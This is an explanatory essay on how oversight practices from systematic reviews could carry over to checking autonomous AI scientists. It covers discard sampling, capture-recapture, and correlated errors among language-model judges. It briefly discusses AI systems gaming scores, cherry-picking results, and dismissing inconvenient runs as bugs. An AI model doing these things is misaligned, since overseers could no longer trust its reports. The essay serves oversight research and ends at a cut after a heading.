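# What overseeing AI systematic reviews can and cannot teach about overseeing AI scientists

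## Systematic reviews, AI scientists and oversight

A systematic review answers a stated question by finding, selecting, appraising and combining all the relevant studies, under rules set in advance. It is one type of evidence synthesis, a family of methods for combining existing studies into one answer. Drug licensing and insurance coverage decisions draw on such reviews. Cochrane, the organisation that pioneered the method in health care, publishes a detailed handbook for conducting them.

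Systematic reviews are slow and expensive. In medicine, two or three people may read the titles and abstracts of tens of thousands of papers for a single review, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication across 195 reviews, and an estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs for one review. It also cites an AI pipeline with a median cost of $22.65 per review. This gap explains why people want AI to do the work, and why the main review organisations issued a joint position on its use in November 2025.

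An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research and chooses its own next steps. It may pick a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, analyse the results and draft the paper. Much of this research is open-ended, meaning that nobody has fixed the question, the method or the test of success beforehand.

Anyone who uses either kind of system needs oversight, meaning a way to find and correct errors in the AI's work before relying on it. Reviewers have spent decades developing ways to do this for human work, and they are now applying them to AI. How much of that experience carries over to AI scientists depends on how much of it rests on the particular structure of a review, which a small example illustrates.

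### One review, step by step

Suppose a ferry company wants to know whether ginger capsules prevent seasickness. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the order in Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022).

The reviewers first turn the company's wish into a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. They ask whether ginger capsules, compared with placebo capsules, reduce the share of adult ferry passengers who vomit during the crossing.

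Next they write the protocol, which fixes the question, the search, the inclusion rules and the analysis before the work starts. Theirs admits only randomised trials, in any language. It names two databases and a trial register to search, and sets a method for combining results. Weak trials stay in the main analysis, which is then repeated without them. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) treats advance planning of the search, the bias assessment, the synthesis and the certainty rating as mandatory for Cochrane reviews, so that reviewers' judgements, as far as possible, do not depend on what the studies found.

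The search returns 640 records. After the team removes duplicates, 500 remain. This set is the corpus.

Reviewers then screen the records, deciding whether each study meets the inclusion rules. Two people independently read all 500 titles and abstracts, and a third person settles the 12 disagreements. The team reads 30 papers in full, excludes 27 and records the reasons, leaving three trials. Cochrane requires at least two people to make the final inclusion decisions independently, with a process for settling disagreements that the team defines in advance. It recommends, but does not require, that at least two people also screen titles and abstracts independently.

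For data extraction, two people separately copy the numbers from the three trials and compare their copies. The weights in the last column come from the pooling step.

| Trial | Vomited, ginger | Vomited, placebo | Risk ratio | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67 | 37% |
| B | 30 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.75 | 48% |
| C | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.00 | 15% |

Risk-of-bias assessment means judging how far a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. In trial A, the crew who recorded the vomiting knew which passengers had taken ginger, so the reviewers rate the trial at high risk of bias.

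Pooling combines the three results into one. The protocol specifies the inverse-variance method, which gives more weight to trials that measure the effect more precisely. If *a* of *n* people vomit on ginger and *c* of *m* on placebo, the weight of a trial is 1 / (1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*m*), which comes to 15.8 for trial A, 20.7 for B and 6.3 for C. Averaging the logarithms of the risk ratios with these weights, then converting the average back to a ratio, gives a pooled risk ratio of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.01). Without trial A, the pooled ratio is 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17).

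The reviewers then rate how certain the evidence is, and most use a scheme called GRADE. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes its four levels (high, moderate, low and very low) and five reasons for lowering a rating: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. The ferry team lowers the rating by one level because the interval includes "no effect" and by another because of trial A. The certainty is therefore low, so the team concludes that ginger may reduce vomiting, from about 200 passengers in 1,000 to about 150.

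Without the protocol, a reviewer who hoped to find an effect could have found some reason to leave out trial C, the small one in which ginger did nothing. The ratio would then have been 0.71, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.99, which just excludes "no effect". Lasserson and colleagues single out excluding selected studies once the effect on the results is known as highly susceptible to bias.

The format also lets outsiders catch plain mistakes. Schünemann and colleagues print a model table on compression stockings for air travellers. One row puts the risk of a symptomless clot at 20 per 1,000 without stockings and 2 per 1,000 with them, with a range of 1 to 8. The risk ratio is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.26. The upper limit of 8 follows from a starting risk of 30 per 1,000, the figure in the table's explanatory note, so the row should evidently read 30 and 3. A reader can work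 this out with the table and a calculator.

### What an AI scientist must decide for itself

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action. This definition includes agents that only propose ideas or only write code, whereas "AI scientist" usually means a more ambitious system that links several stages.

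An AI scientist asked to make an image classifier work better on blurred photographs would go through stages that roughly match the nine steps of the ferry review.

| Step in a review | What the AI scientist does | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Turns the request into a hypothesis, such as "training on blurred pictures helps" | Which hypothesis deserves a test, and when to swap it for another |
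| Protocol | Drafts a plan and revises it as results arrive | Whether the plan binds it at all |
| Search | Looks up earlier methods and datasets | How far to look before treating the idea as new |
| Screening | Chooses datasets and rival methods for comparison | What makes a comparison fair |
| Data extraction | Writes code, runs experiments, collects the scores | What to measure, and when to stop |
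| Risk of bias | Criticises its own design | Which flaws matter, often with no standard checklist |
| Pooling | Analyses its runs | Which runs count and which were "bugs" |
| Certainty | States how firmly the results support the claim | What scale of confidence to use |
| Conclusion | Drafts a paper | How broad a claim to make |

Errors can enter at each decision in the last column. Ding and colleagues list a weak baseline (a comparison method that is too easy to beat), a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, and a result picked afterwards from many attempts. The ferry reviewer faced the last of these temptations on a smaller scale. If an agent tries 20 useless ideas, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports only the best result looks the same as a paper by someone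 who tried one idea.

Outsiders often lack the records they would need to tell which it was. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

The two kinds of system are less distinct than they look in the table. PARIS, which Cruz and colleagues built, runs a whole literature review with 15 specialised AI agents. The steps run in a fixed order, but each agent decides how to do its own step, including what code to write. An AI scientist can also choose which step comes next.

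### Six features of a review

Six structural features set the ferry review apart from the blurred-photograph project.

- A fixed question. The team may not switch to headaches because the vomiting results are dull.
- Written rules. The protocol tells the screeners what counts as eligible, so a checker can compare each decision with a text.
- A bounded corpus. The screeners must sort 500 records and no others. A trial that they wrongly reject is still somewhere in the pile, though a trial that the search never found is not.
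- Separable stages. Each stage ends in something that a checker can examine by itself, such as a list of included trials or a table of numbers.
- Duplicate work that people can compare line by line. Two screeners produce two columns of yes and no over the same 500 rows. Two AI scientists with the same request may produce two papers about different hypotheses, with no rows to line up.
- Reference answers. These are answers that people accept as correct and against which they can score an AI's output, for instance the list of trials that a careful published review included.

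### Six ways of overseeing the work

Reviewers have also developed checking habits or borrowed them from other fields. Six of these might be used to check AI scientists.

- Writing the plan before seeing the results. In a review this is the protocol. Teams may change it, but Lasserson and colleagues ask them to declare the changes and never to base them on how they affect the outcome.
- Sampling what was discarded. Someone rereads a random portion of the 470 records that the ferry team rejected on title and abstract. If 100 rereadings turn up an eligible trial, the screeners have probably lost others too.
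- Duplicate independent work, with disagreements sent to a person. In the ferry review this cut the third reader's load from 500 records to 12. It fails when both workers tend to go wrong on the same items, since they then agree on the mistake and nobody looks. Such mistakes are known as correlated errors.
- A source for every claim. The recorded link from a claim to the passage, data or code that supports it is its provenance. Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, attaches to each extracted value the quotation, table or figure it came from, so that a reviewer does not have to hunt through the paper.
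- A check at each stage. Cruz and colleagues point out that a record missed in the search cannot reappear in the synthesis, so it pays to catch errors early. PARIS stops three times for a person to rule on borderline papers, on whether the corpus is adequate and on the outline. When its developers audited two runs, they found counts that had drifted from one agent to the next and checkpoint decisions that people had delegated or left unrecorded. A stop built into the software evidently does not guarantee that somebody checked.
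- A full count of what was tried and dropped. Review teams publish a flow diagram, in this case from 640 records to 500 to 30 to 3. It is part of PRISMA, a reporting guideline whose companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, explains that reports should allow others to judge, replicate or update a review. An AI scientist's equivalent would list every hypothesis, run and analysis that it abandoned.

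### Why reviews became a testbed

A testbed is a setting where people try out oversight methods because they can measure the results there. Before the current wave of AI scientists, Ought, a non-profit machine-learning lab, made the best-known proposal to use literature reviews in roughly this way.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways to supervise an AI system. When developers supervise outcomes, they score the final result and make whatever internal changes raise the score. When they supervise process, they break the task into steps that a person can understand and judge whether each step is the right thing to do. In Ought's example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having watched many similar telescopes succeed.

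Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. First, outcomes are often missing. For example, nobody can train a system on the results of a thirty-year forecast. Second, a system under pressure to score well may learn to game the score.

Ought used literature review as its model task. To learn whether iron supplements would help, a reader clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each study fits the question, is a randomised trial and has a tolerable risk of bias, discards those that fail, and summarises the rest. If no studies are left, the reader relaxes the question and searches again, though a protocol would restrict this step. A person can check each of these steps.

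Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) gives three reasons for starting with reviews. Reviewing already has "a rich discipline", researchers must know the state of a field before they can extend it, and help with reviews is what researchers most wanted. Only the first reason bears on oversight. Ought planned to move on to other research tasks, such as evaluating project directions, and eventually to open-ended reasoning in general. It conceded that systems trained as a whole on final results can almost always beat more structured systems on any one metric, and had already displaced them in vision and language processing.

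Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Iterated Decomposition* by breaking review-style questions into steps, looking for the step that failed, and repairing it. One task was to say whether a medical trial used a placebo. Their starting system answered from the paragraph of the paper it judged most relevant, and it was right for 71% of 48 trials. In all 14 failures, the trial did use a placebo but the system had picked the wrong paragraph. A version that checked every paragraph and combined the answers reached 98%. On the harder task of describing the placebo, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials.

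The experiment is persuasive mainly because it located the faults. Someone who saw only the final answers would have known that the system failed, but not where. Two details weaken the case. A simple keyword search got 94% on the yes-or-no question, so the more elaborate system helped only with the description, where the keyword search got 10%. The developers also found the faults by comparing outputs with known answers, noting that "we always have access to the correct answer". Ought had recommended supervising process because it should work where outcomes are unavailable, but this experiment tested it where they were available. Using known answers is appropriate in a testbed, but it leaves open whether a supervisor without them would have found the same faults.

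Elicit, which began as Ought's product and is now an independent public benefit corporation, still describes itself as built on supervised process. Its *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, restates the aim as turning tasks that are hard to verify into tasks that are easy to verify. Elicit's latest method is what it calls explicit research programs, an abstraction of the systematic review that makes it easier to check how a model reached its answer. The company has a commercial interest in the idea, and the update gives no measurements of how well it works outside reviews.

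### Judgement in reviews, and checks in open research

Preparing a systematic review "involves many judgements", as Lasserson and colleagues put it, so it would be unfair to treat reviews as clerical work. Even experienced reviewers disagree about risk of bias. Reviewers also usually know some of the literature before they write the protocol, so the plan is never wholly blind to it. In the ferry review, a colleague might have rated trial A's problem as minor, which would have made the certainty moderate instead of low. No reference answer settles which rating is right. Reppert and colleagues met the same difficulty when they asked how well patients had kept to a treatment. They found this question more subjective than naming the groups in a trial, and classed it with "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria on which experts agree.

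Machines can check some parts of open-ended research. Ding and colleagues point to proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof, and to FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator runs them to see which ones work. They also cite the "Robot Scientist" experiments in yeast genetics, which began two decades ago and recorded hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form, so that people could audit each claim even though nobody had known the answers beforehand. Part of the blurred-photograph project can be checked this way too, because anyone with the trained classifier and a set of test pictures set aside for the purpose can recompute its accuracy, however the AI scientist came up with the idea.

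## How missed studies and errors are counted

Omissions are harder to detect than a wrong accuracy figure, because a trial that screeners wrongly discarded or an error that every checker missed leaves nothing in the review to recompute. Reviewers use statistics to estimate how many omissions there are. They sample the records they discarded, compare the results of independent searches, and measure how often two checkers make mistakes on the same items. Each method relies on particular features of a review and fails in a different way when a project lacks them.

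### Sampling the discarded records

In a hypothetical review, an AI screens 20,000 records, keeps 400 and discards 19,600. People read the 400 in full and find 200 eligible studies. To estimate how many eligible studies the AI discarded, a reviewer checks a random sample of 1,500 discards and finds none.

The discard pile may still contain eligible studies even if a random sample of 1,500 records contains none. If a share *p* of the pile is eligible, the chance of such a sample is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%. That value is the 95% upper limit on the share, and the rule of three approximates it as 3/*n* after *n* draws with no eligible studies. For a pile of 19,600 records, the limit is 3/1,500 of 19,600, or about 39 missed studies. The review found 200 eligible studies, so its recall, the share of all eligible studies that it found, is then at least 200/239, or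 about 84%.

The rule of three slightly overstates the limit, since it treats each draw as if the reader had put the record back in the pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, set out an exact version for a finite pile. For the invented review, the two methods give these limits:

| Discards reread, none eligible | Missed at most (rule of three) | Recall at least | Missed at most (exact) | Recall at least |
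|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 196 | 51% | 193 | 51% |
| 1,500 | 39 | 84% | 37 | 84% |
| 6,000 | 10 | 95% | 8 | 96% |
| 12,400 | 5 | 98% | 2 | 99% |

The last few points of recall take the most rereading. To establish a floor of 99%, someone would have to reread nearly two thirds of the pile, which would remove much of the reason for using an AI. Finding even one eligible study in the sample of 1,500 would raise the limit to about 60 missed studies and lower the floor to about 77%.

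Recall is harder to establish for small reviews because it depends on the total number of eligible studies. The ferry team found three trials and rejected 470 records on title and abstract. If they reread 100 of those records and found no eligible trials, they could still have missed 12, so recall could be as low as 20%. To rule out even one missed trial with 95% confidence, they would have to reread 447 of the 470.

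Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that checking the AI's accepted records, however carefully, cannot replace this work. The 400 accepted records could be exactly the same whether none of the 19,600 discards were eligible or all of them were, so examining only the accepted records gives no upper limit on how many eligible records the AI missed.

They also prove that no cleverer way of choosing which discards to check helps much. A plain random sample needs about 5,070 records, all correctly discarded, to show that the invented review missed at most nine studies. Any valid scheme that passes a flawless screening 95% of the time needs at least about 1,760 on average, even if it chooses each record based on the earlier ones.

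The guarantee holds only if the reviewers finalize the screening method before they look at the sample. If they find a missed study in the sample and rewrite the AI's instructions to catch studies like it, they need a fresh sample to certify the new version, because the old one influenced the method. This matters more with AI than with human screeners, since changing an instruction and rerunning the screening takes little effort and a team may do it many times.

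Even a properly drawn sample leaves two kinds of missed study uncounted. The first is any study that the search never returned, since it is not among the 20,000 records. The second is any eligible study that the checker also fails to recognise. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a partial remedy for the second kind. If the checker is known to recognise at least 80% of the eligible studies in the pile, dividing the upper limit on missed studies by 0.8 makes it valid again. The limit then rises from 39 to 49, and the lower limit on recall drops to about 80%.

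The 80% has to hold for the records that the AI discarded, and those may be the ones that are hard to recognise. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) tested four AI set-ups on two screening benchmarks with expert labels, which contained 10 and 38 eligible studies. In each benchmark, all four set-ups missed the same study. One set-up combined the models used in the others, so this is weaker evidence than four independent failures. Huang and Lin think the two missed studies sit on the boundary of the inclusion rules, where reasonable reviewers disagree. If so, whether the AI made a mistake depends on which reviewer's reading of the rules is used.

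Reviewers may also care less about recall than about the answer. Thirty-nine missed studies could overturn a review's conclusion or leave it unchanged. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes rules that end screening once reviewers have enough evidence to answer their question, whatever share of the studies they have found. In reviews of diagnostic tests, these rules gave results comparable to those of recall-based rules, and reviewers examined substantially fewer documents. This approach is attractive for open-ended research, where a complete collection is rarely the goal, but it requires a question stable enough for someone to judge when there is enough evidence to answer it.

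### Estimating what two searches both missed

Capture-recapture can partly estimate how many studies no search returned. The Danish biologist Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds 80 eligible studies, a second finds 70, and 56 appear in both. The second search found 70% of the first search's studies (56 of 80). If it also found 70% of all eligible studies, there are 70/0.7 = 100 in total. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 80 × 70 / 56. Together the searches found 94 different studies, so they missed about 6.

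An estimate this small is unreliable. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives a corrected formula that also gives a margin of error. For these numbers, it yields 6.7 missed studies with a standard deviation of 3.5. The paper applies the formula to a review of endometriosis in which one author had found 177 papers and another 265, with 171 found by both. The formula estimated that they had missed about 4 papers beyond the 271 they had found between them.

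Other reviewers have used the method to judge a search as a whole. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, compared a Medline search with a hand search of a decade of one diabetes journal. They estimated that there were 160 trials in all and that both methods had missed 2 of them. Kastner, Straus and colleagues compared four databases and estimated larger gaps. The reviewers knew of 42 of an estimated 49 eligible articles, and 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 potentially relevant ones.

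This arithmetic is valid only if the two searches are independent and every study is equally easy to find. Neither condition quite holds in practice, and the usual failure makes the search look more complete than it is. If there were really 140 eligible studies, and 40 of them appeared in regional journals that neither database covers, the searches could still find 80 and 70 of the other 100, with 56 in common. The estimate would still be 100, and the team would believe it had found 94% of the literature when it had found 67%.

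The formula also underestimates the total when the searches' misses are only partly correlated. Suppose two searches find 80 and 70 of 100 eligible studies, and their misses correlate at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. About 65 studies then turn up in both searches, compared with 56 if the misses were unrelated. Together the searches find 85 different studies, and the formula gives a total of 86. The team concludes that it has missed one study when it has missed 15.

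Spoor and colleagues warned of this in 1996, and noted that the estimate is too high instead when searches tend to find different studies. The standard precaution is to add sources. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a scoping review of studies that count disease cases the same way, testing two sources for dependence requires at least a third. But a third source cannot reveal a blind spot that all three share. Webster and Kemp accept that the method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than others, but argue that a lower bound on what a search missed is better than no estimate, which is fair as long as readers treat the number as a lower bound.

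### When checkers share their mistakes

The same problem arises whenever one worker checks another. Suppose two checkers examine an AI's work and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, an error slips past both with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses correlate at 0.5, the probability is

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

In a body of work with 200 errors, 11 would get past both checkers instead of 2, because the second checker would miss 55% of the errors the first one missed instead of 10%.

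Correlation between checkers limits how much adding more of them helps. If every pair correlates at ρ, a panel of *n* checkers provides about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent checkers. This number approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent checkers.

It therefore matters how strongly the errors of different language models correlate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On another test the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. When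 Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it inflated the scores of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure of similarity.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, which is useful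 but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. The models are also older than today's best.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges. Each judge picked the better of two answers, and the researchers compared the picks with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models (models anyone can download) were right only 63% of the time. Their errors correlated at about 0.2, so the ten were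 equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

The stronger models' errors are more correlated, but this does not make them worse checkers. At 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56, two models are both wrong on about 5% of items. Two open-weight models with 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20 are both wrong on about 16%. The correlation does make agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right. If the frontier models' errors were independent, two models that each err on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.6%, not 5%.

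On the average figures reported by Hossain and colleagues, a strong model paired with a weaker, less similar one would both be wrong on roughly 5% of items, about the same as two frontier models. The errors of the frontier models, a group that also included three Gemini models, correlated at only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models, but the weaker model makes so many mistakes of its own that the two would still be wrong together about as often. The mixed pair would also disagree on about 35% of items instead of 11%, and a person would have to settle every disagreement.

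It is not clear why the strong models share so many errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for the open-weight models, and the correlation on the main test barely moved. They also fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning to test whether such training makes models alike, and the correlation fell slightly.

Both panel studies used short items with reference labels, which is quite different from judging a research project. Forecasting is a little closer, because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The comparison is loose, because part of the models' correlation must reflect events that would have surprised anyone, and the human range comes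 from separate research. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a second model adds little where evidence is limited.

In reviews, two extractions can match because they share an error, so a match is limited evidence that both are correct. In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents fill in the same table from clinical trial papers, one by reading whole documents and the other by searching for passages. They flagged for human review the 15.6% of cells where the agents disagreed or a further check failed. Those cells held 40% of the errors, so the other 60% were in cells where the agents agreed and the check passed.

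### Without a list, a unit or a rule

An AI scientist's work lacks some of the features that make these calculations possible. In the project to improve an image classifier on blurred photographs, for example, the most important omission might be a hypothesis that nobody tested, such as that the camera's settings matter more than the training pictures.

Discard sampling fails for an AI scientist because there is no set of untried hypotheses to sample from. The limit of 39 missed studies came from multiplying a rate by 19,600, and there is no corresponding rate or total here. A team could make a list, say by asking several models for 1,000 hypotheses, and sample the ones that the AI scientist passed over. The resulting bound would cover only those 1,000. If the models generate hypotheses similar to the AI scientist's, the list will tend to leave out the same ones.

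Capture-recapture can estimate how many things there are to find without a full list of them, but it needs a rule for deciding when two searchers have found the same thing. Suppose two AI scientists each propose 20 hypotheses about blurred photographs. One proposes "training on blurred pictures helps" and the other "adding motion blur to a tenth of the training pictures helps". A strict reader counts these as different hypotheses, and a lenient reader counts them as one. If the strict reader finds 2 matches between the two lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 2 = 200. If the lenient reader finds 10, it is 40. The estimate depends almost entirely on the matching rule, and no protocol specifies one.

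The method can be used well beyond reviews when people agree on the unit being counted. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses related statistics to estimate how many theorems a language model could name if someone kept asking. When the researchers hid part of each model's answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part would contain, the predictions closely matched the true counts. This works because two differently worded answers can be recognised as the same theorem.

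Documents are a middle case. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI research agent had to estimate the size of an unlisted collection of documents, some of which reappeared as copies on other sites. In its first attempt, the agent mentioned capture-recapture but did a simple scale-up, and estimated 100 documents for one source. A critic program found from the record of the agent's steps that the agent had downloaded digital fingerprints of the documents, which would have identified copies, but never used them. In its second attempt, the agent used a formula based on how many documents had turned up once (336) and twice (51), and its estimate for that source rose to about 1,498. Its new overall estimate was closer to the truth but too high. Whoever set the task could see the overshoot because they knew the true figure, which nobody would know in a real project.

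The loss of a settled rule of correctness is the most damaging, because every calculation so far assumes that somebody can eventually say whether an item is an error. Without that rule, people can observe only how often two checkers disagree, which is a poor guide to how many errors both miss. Suppose two checkers give yes-or-no verdicts on whether each comparison in a paper is fair, and they disagree on 9% of them. If their errors are independent, each could be wrong 4.7% of the time, and both would be wrong on 0.2% of the comparisons. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each could be wrong 10% of the time, and both would be wrong on 5.5%. The number of hidden errors differs by a factor of about 25, even though the observed disagreement is the same.

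Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A team could assemble such a set for clear-cut parts of a research project, such as whether a script used the right data file. But experts may not agree on the right answer to a question like whether a hypothesis was worth testing.

### Lists that an open-ended project still produces

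Much of what an AI scientist does still leaves finite records, even when its question is open-ended. People can list the experiments it runs, the files it writes and the claims it makes, and sample from each list.

Suppose the blurred-photograph project logged 400 runs, of which the AI scientist reported 40 and dismissed 360 as bugs. A person draws 120 of the dismissed runs at random and finds that all 120 were rightly dismissed. By the exact method, with 95% confidence, the AI scientist wrongly dismissed at most 7 of the 360. The proof about accepted records also applies here, so a person who examines only the 40 reported runs or the finished paper, however carefully, can learn nothing about the other 360.

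When a list is short, it makes more sense to check every item than to check a sample. Suppose a paper makes 60 claims and a person checks 20 at random against the underlying data without finding an error. At 95% confidence, as many as 6 of the 60 could still be wrong. Ruling out even one wrong claim at that confidence would take 57 checks, so the person might as well check all 60.

Capture-recapture can also estimate the number of faults in a finished product. If one checker finds 12 faults in the project's code, a second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15, of which the two have found 14. Two language models would probably miss some of the same faults, so their estimate is safer to treat as a minimum.

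These uses need a complete log that the AI scientist cannot edit and a random draw that it does not control. Many current systems lack such a log, since few of those that Ding and colleagues examined came with seeds or execution logs. The person who checks must also be able to tell a genuine bug from an inconvenient result. This is easy when a run crashed, but when a run finished normally with a disappointing score, it may take as much judgement as the original research.

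## Arguments for and against carrying lessons to open-ended research

Reviewers know roughly how well their checks work on systematic reviews because they have tried them there. Few people have tried the same checks on an AI scientist that decides for itself which disappointing results were caused by bugs, so anyone who expects the checks to work there is extrapolating. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of inference mostly in biology and economics, where researchers test a substance on rats, or a policy in one town, and want to know what it will do in people or in other towns.

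### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks when researchers may transfer a causal claim from the population they studied to another that they cannot study directly. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that certain moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. An experiment on people would be unethical, so researchers had to work out whether people are more like rats or mice.

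As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, that judgement seems to require the knowledge researchers lack. To show that the rat is the right animal, they would have to know how aflatoxin acts in people, in which case they would not need the rat. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Using reviews as a testbed raises the same problem. Showing that double-checking works on AI scientists as it does on reviews would seem to require measuring how well it works on AI scientists, which the testbed was supposed to make unnecessary.

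One option is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it should not. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. A team that had never looked at how AI scientists fail would know of no reason to doubt its checks.

Steel's answer is to compare the two populations only at the steps where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. For aflatoxin, that meant comparing metabolism. The first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers learned this about humans partly from cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better model for humans without having to trace the whole path from poison to tumour in a living person.

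The comparison is most informative at a late stage through which every influence must pass. If a change in exposure still shows up there, any upstream differences were not large enough to block it (Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*).

This method supports a fairly weak conclusion. According to *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009), Steel's theorem lets researchers infer that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans if at least some humans have the mechanism intact. It does not give the size of the effect. By the same reasoning, experience with reviews might justify believing that rereading an AI scientist's dismissed runs will catch some mistakes, but it cannot justify a figure such as "84% recall".

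The theorem also assumes that no routes in the mechanism push in opposite directions. Oversight may not meet this condition, for instance if a second checker catches some errors but makes the first less careful.

Khosrowi raises a harder problem, which is that policymakers usually have to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in the target population. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed, and those exposed were more likely to develop liver cancer. The open question was whether the cause was aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another. The answer depends on whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing, and officials cannot learn that from data collected where there are no nets.

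Khosrowi suggests testing the parts researchers can isolate, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking local people what they would do with a net. Similarly, a team could plant known errors in an AI scientist's logs and see whether checkers find them. The test would be informative only if the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones.

### Where each check could break

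Steel's method suggests asking what makes each oversight practice work in a review, and whether open-ended research has the same feature.

| Practice | What it relies on in a review | Whether open-ended research has it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before results | A fixed question, so that departures from the plan stand out | For a single experiment, but rarely for a whole project |
| Sampling of discards | A complete list of rejected items | For logged runs, but not for untried hypotheses |
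| Duplicate work | Outputs that line up, from workers who err on different items | When two agents repeat one analysis, if their errors differ |
| A source for every claim | Claims that rest on a passage or number | For measurements, but only partly for explanations |
| A check at each stage | Stages that end in something a checker can judge | Partly, since stages repeat and some faults show up late |
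| A full count of what was tried | Agreed units and a complete record | For runs, if the log is complete |

A review team has little reason to change its question, but an AI scientist would be a poor researcher if it never changed its plan. It can still commit to a plan for a single experiment. For example, before training an image classifier, it can record which test images and which score it will use to judge the result. But a trial run may take only minutes, so a dated plan is weak evidence that the plan came before any results, unless the log also rules out earlier, unrecorded runs.

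Linking claims to sources has a similar limit. If the AI scientist reports that accuracy rose by three points, a link to the run lets anyone confirm it. But no single record can confirm a claim that accuracy rose because the classifier learned to handle blur. The gain might have come from more training pictures of any kind, and a checker would have to think of that possibility.

All six practices share a late stage of the kind that Steel recommends comparing, in which a person or program looks at an item and recognises an error in it. Nobody can correct the error before then. Someone checking a screener's decisions can judge them against the inclusion rules. The crucial comparison is therefore how reliably people recognise errors in reviews versus open-ended research.

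### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

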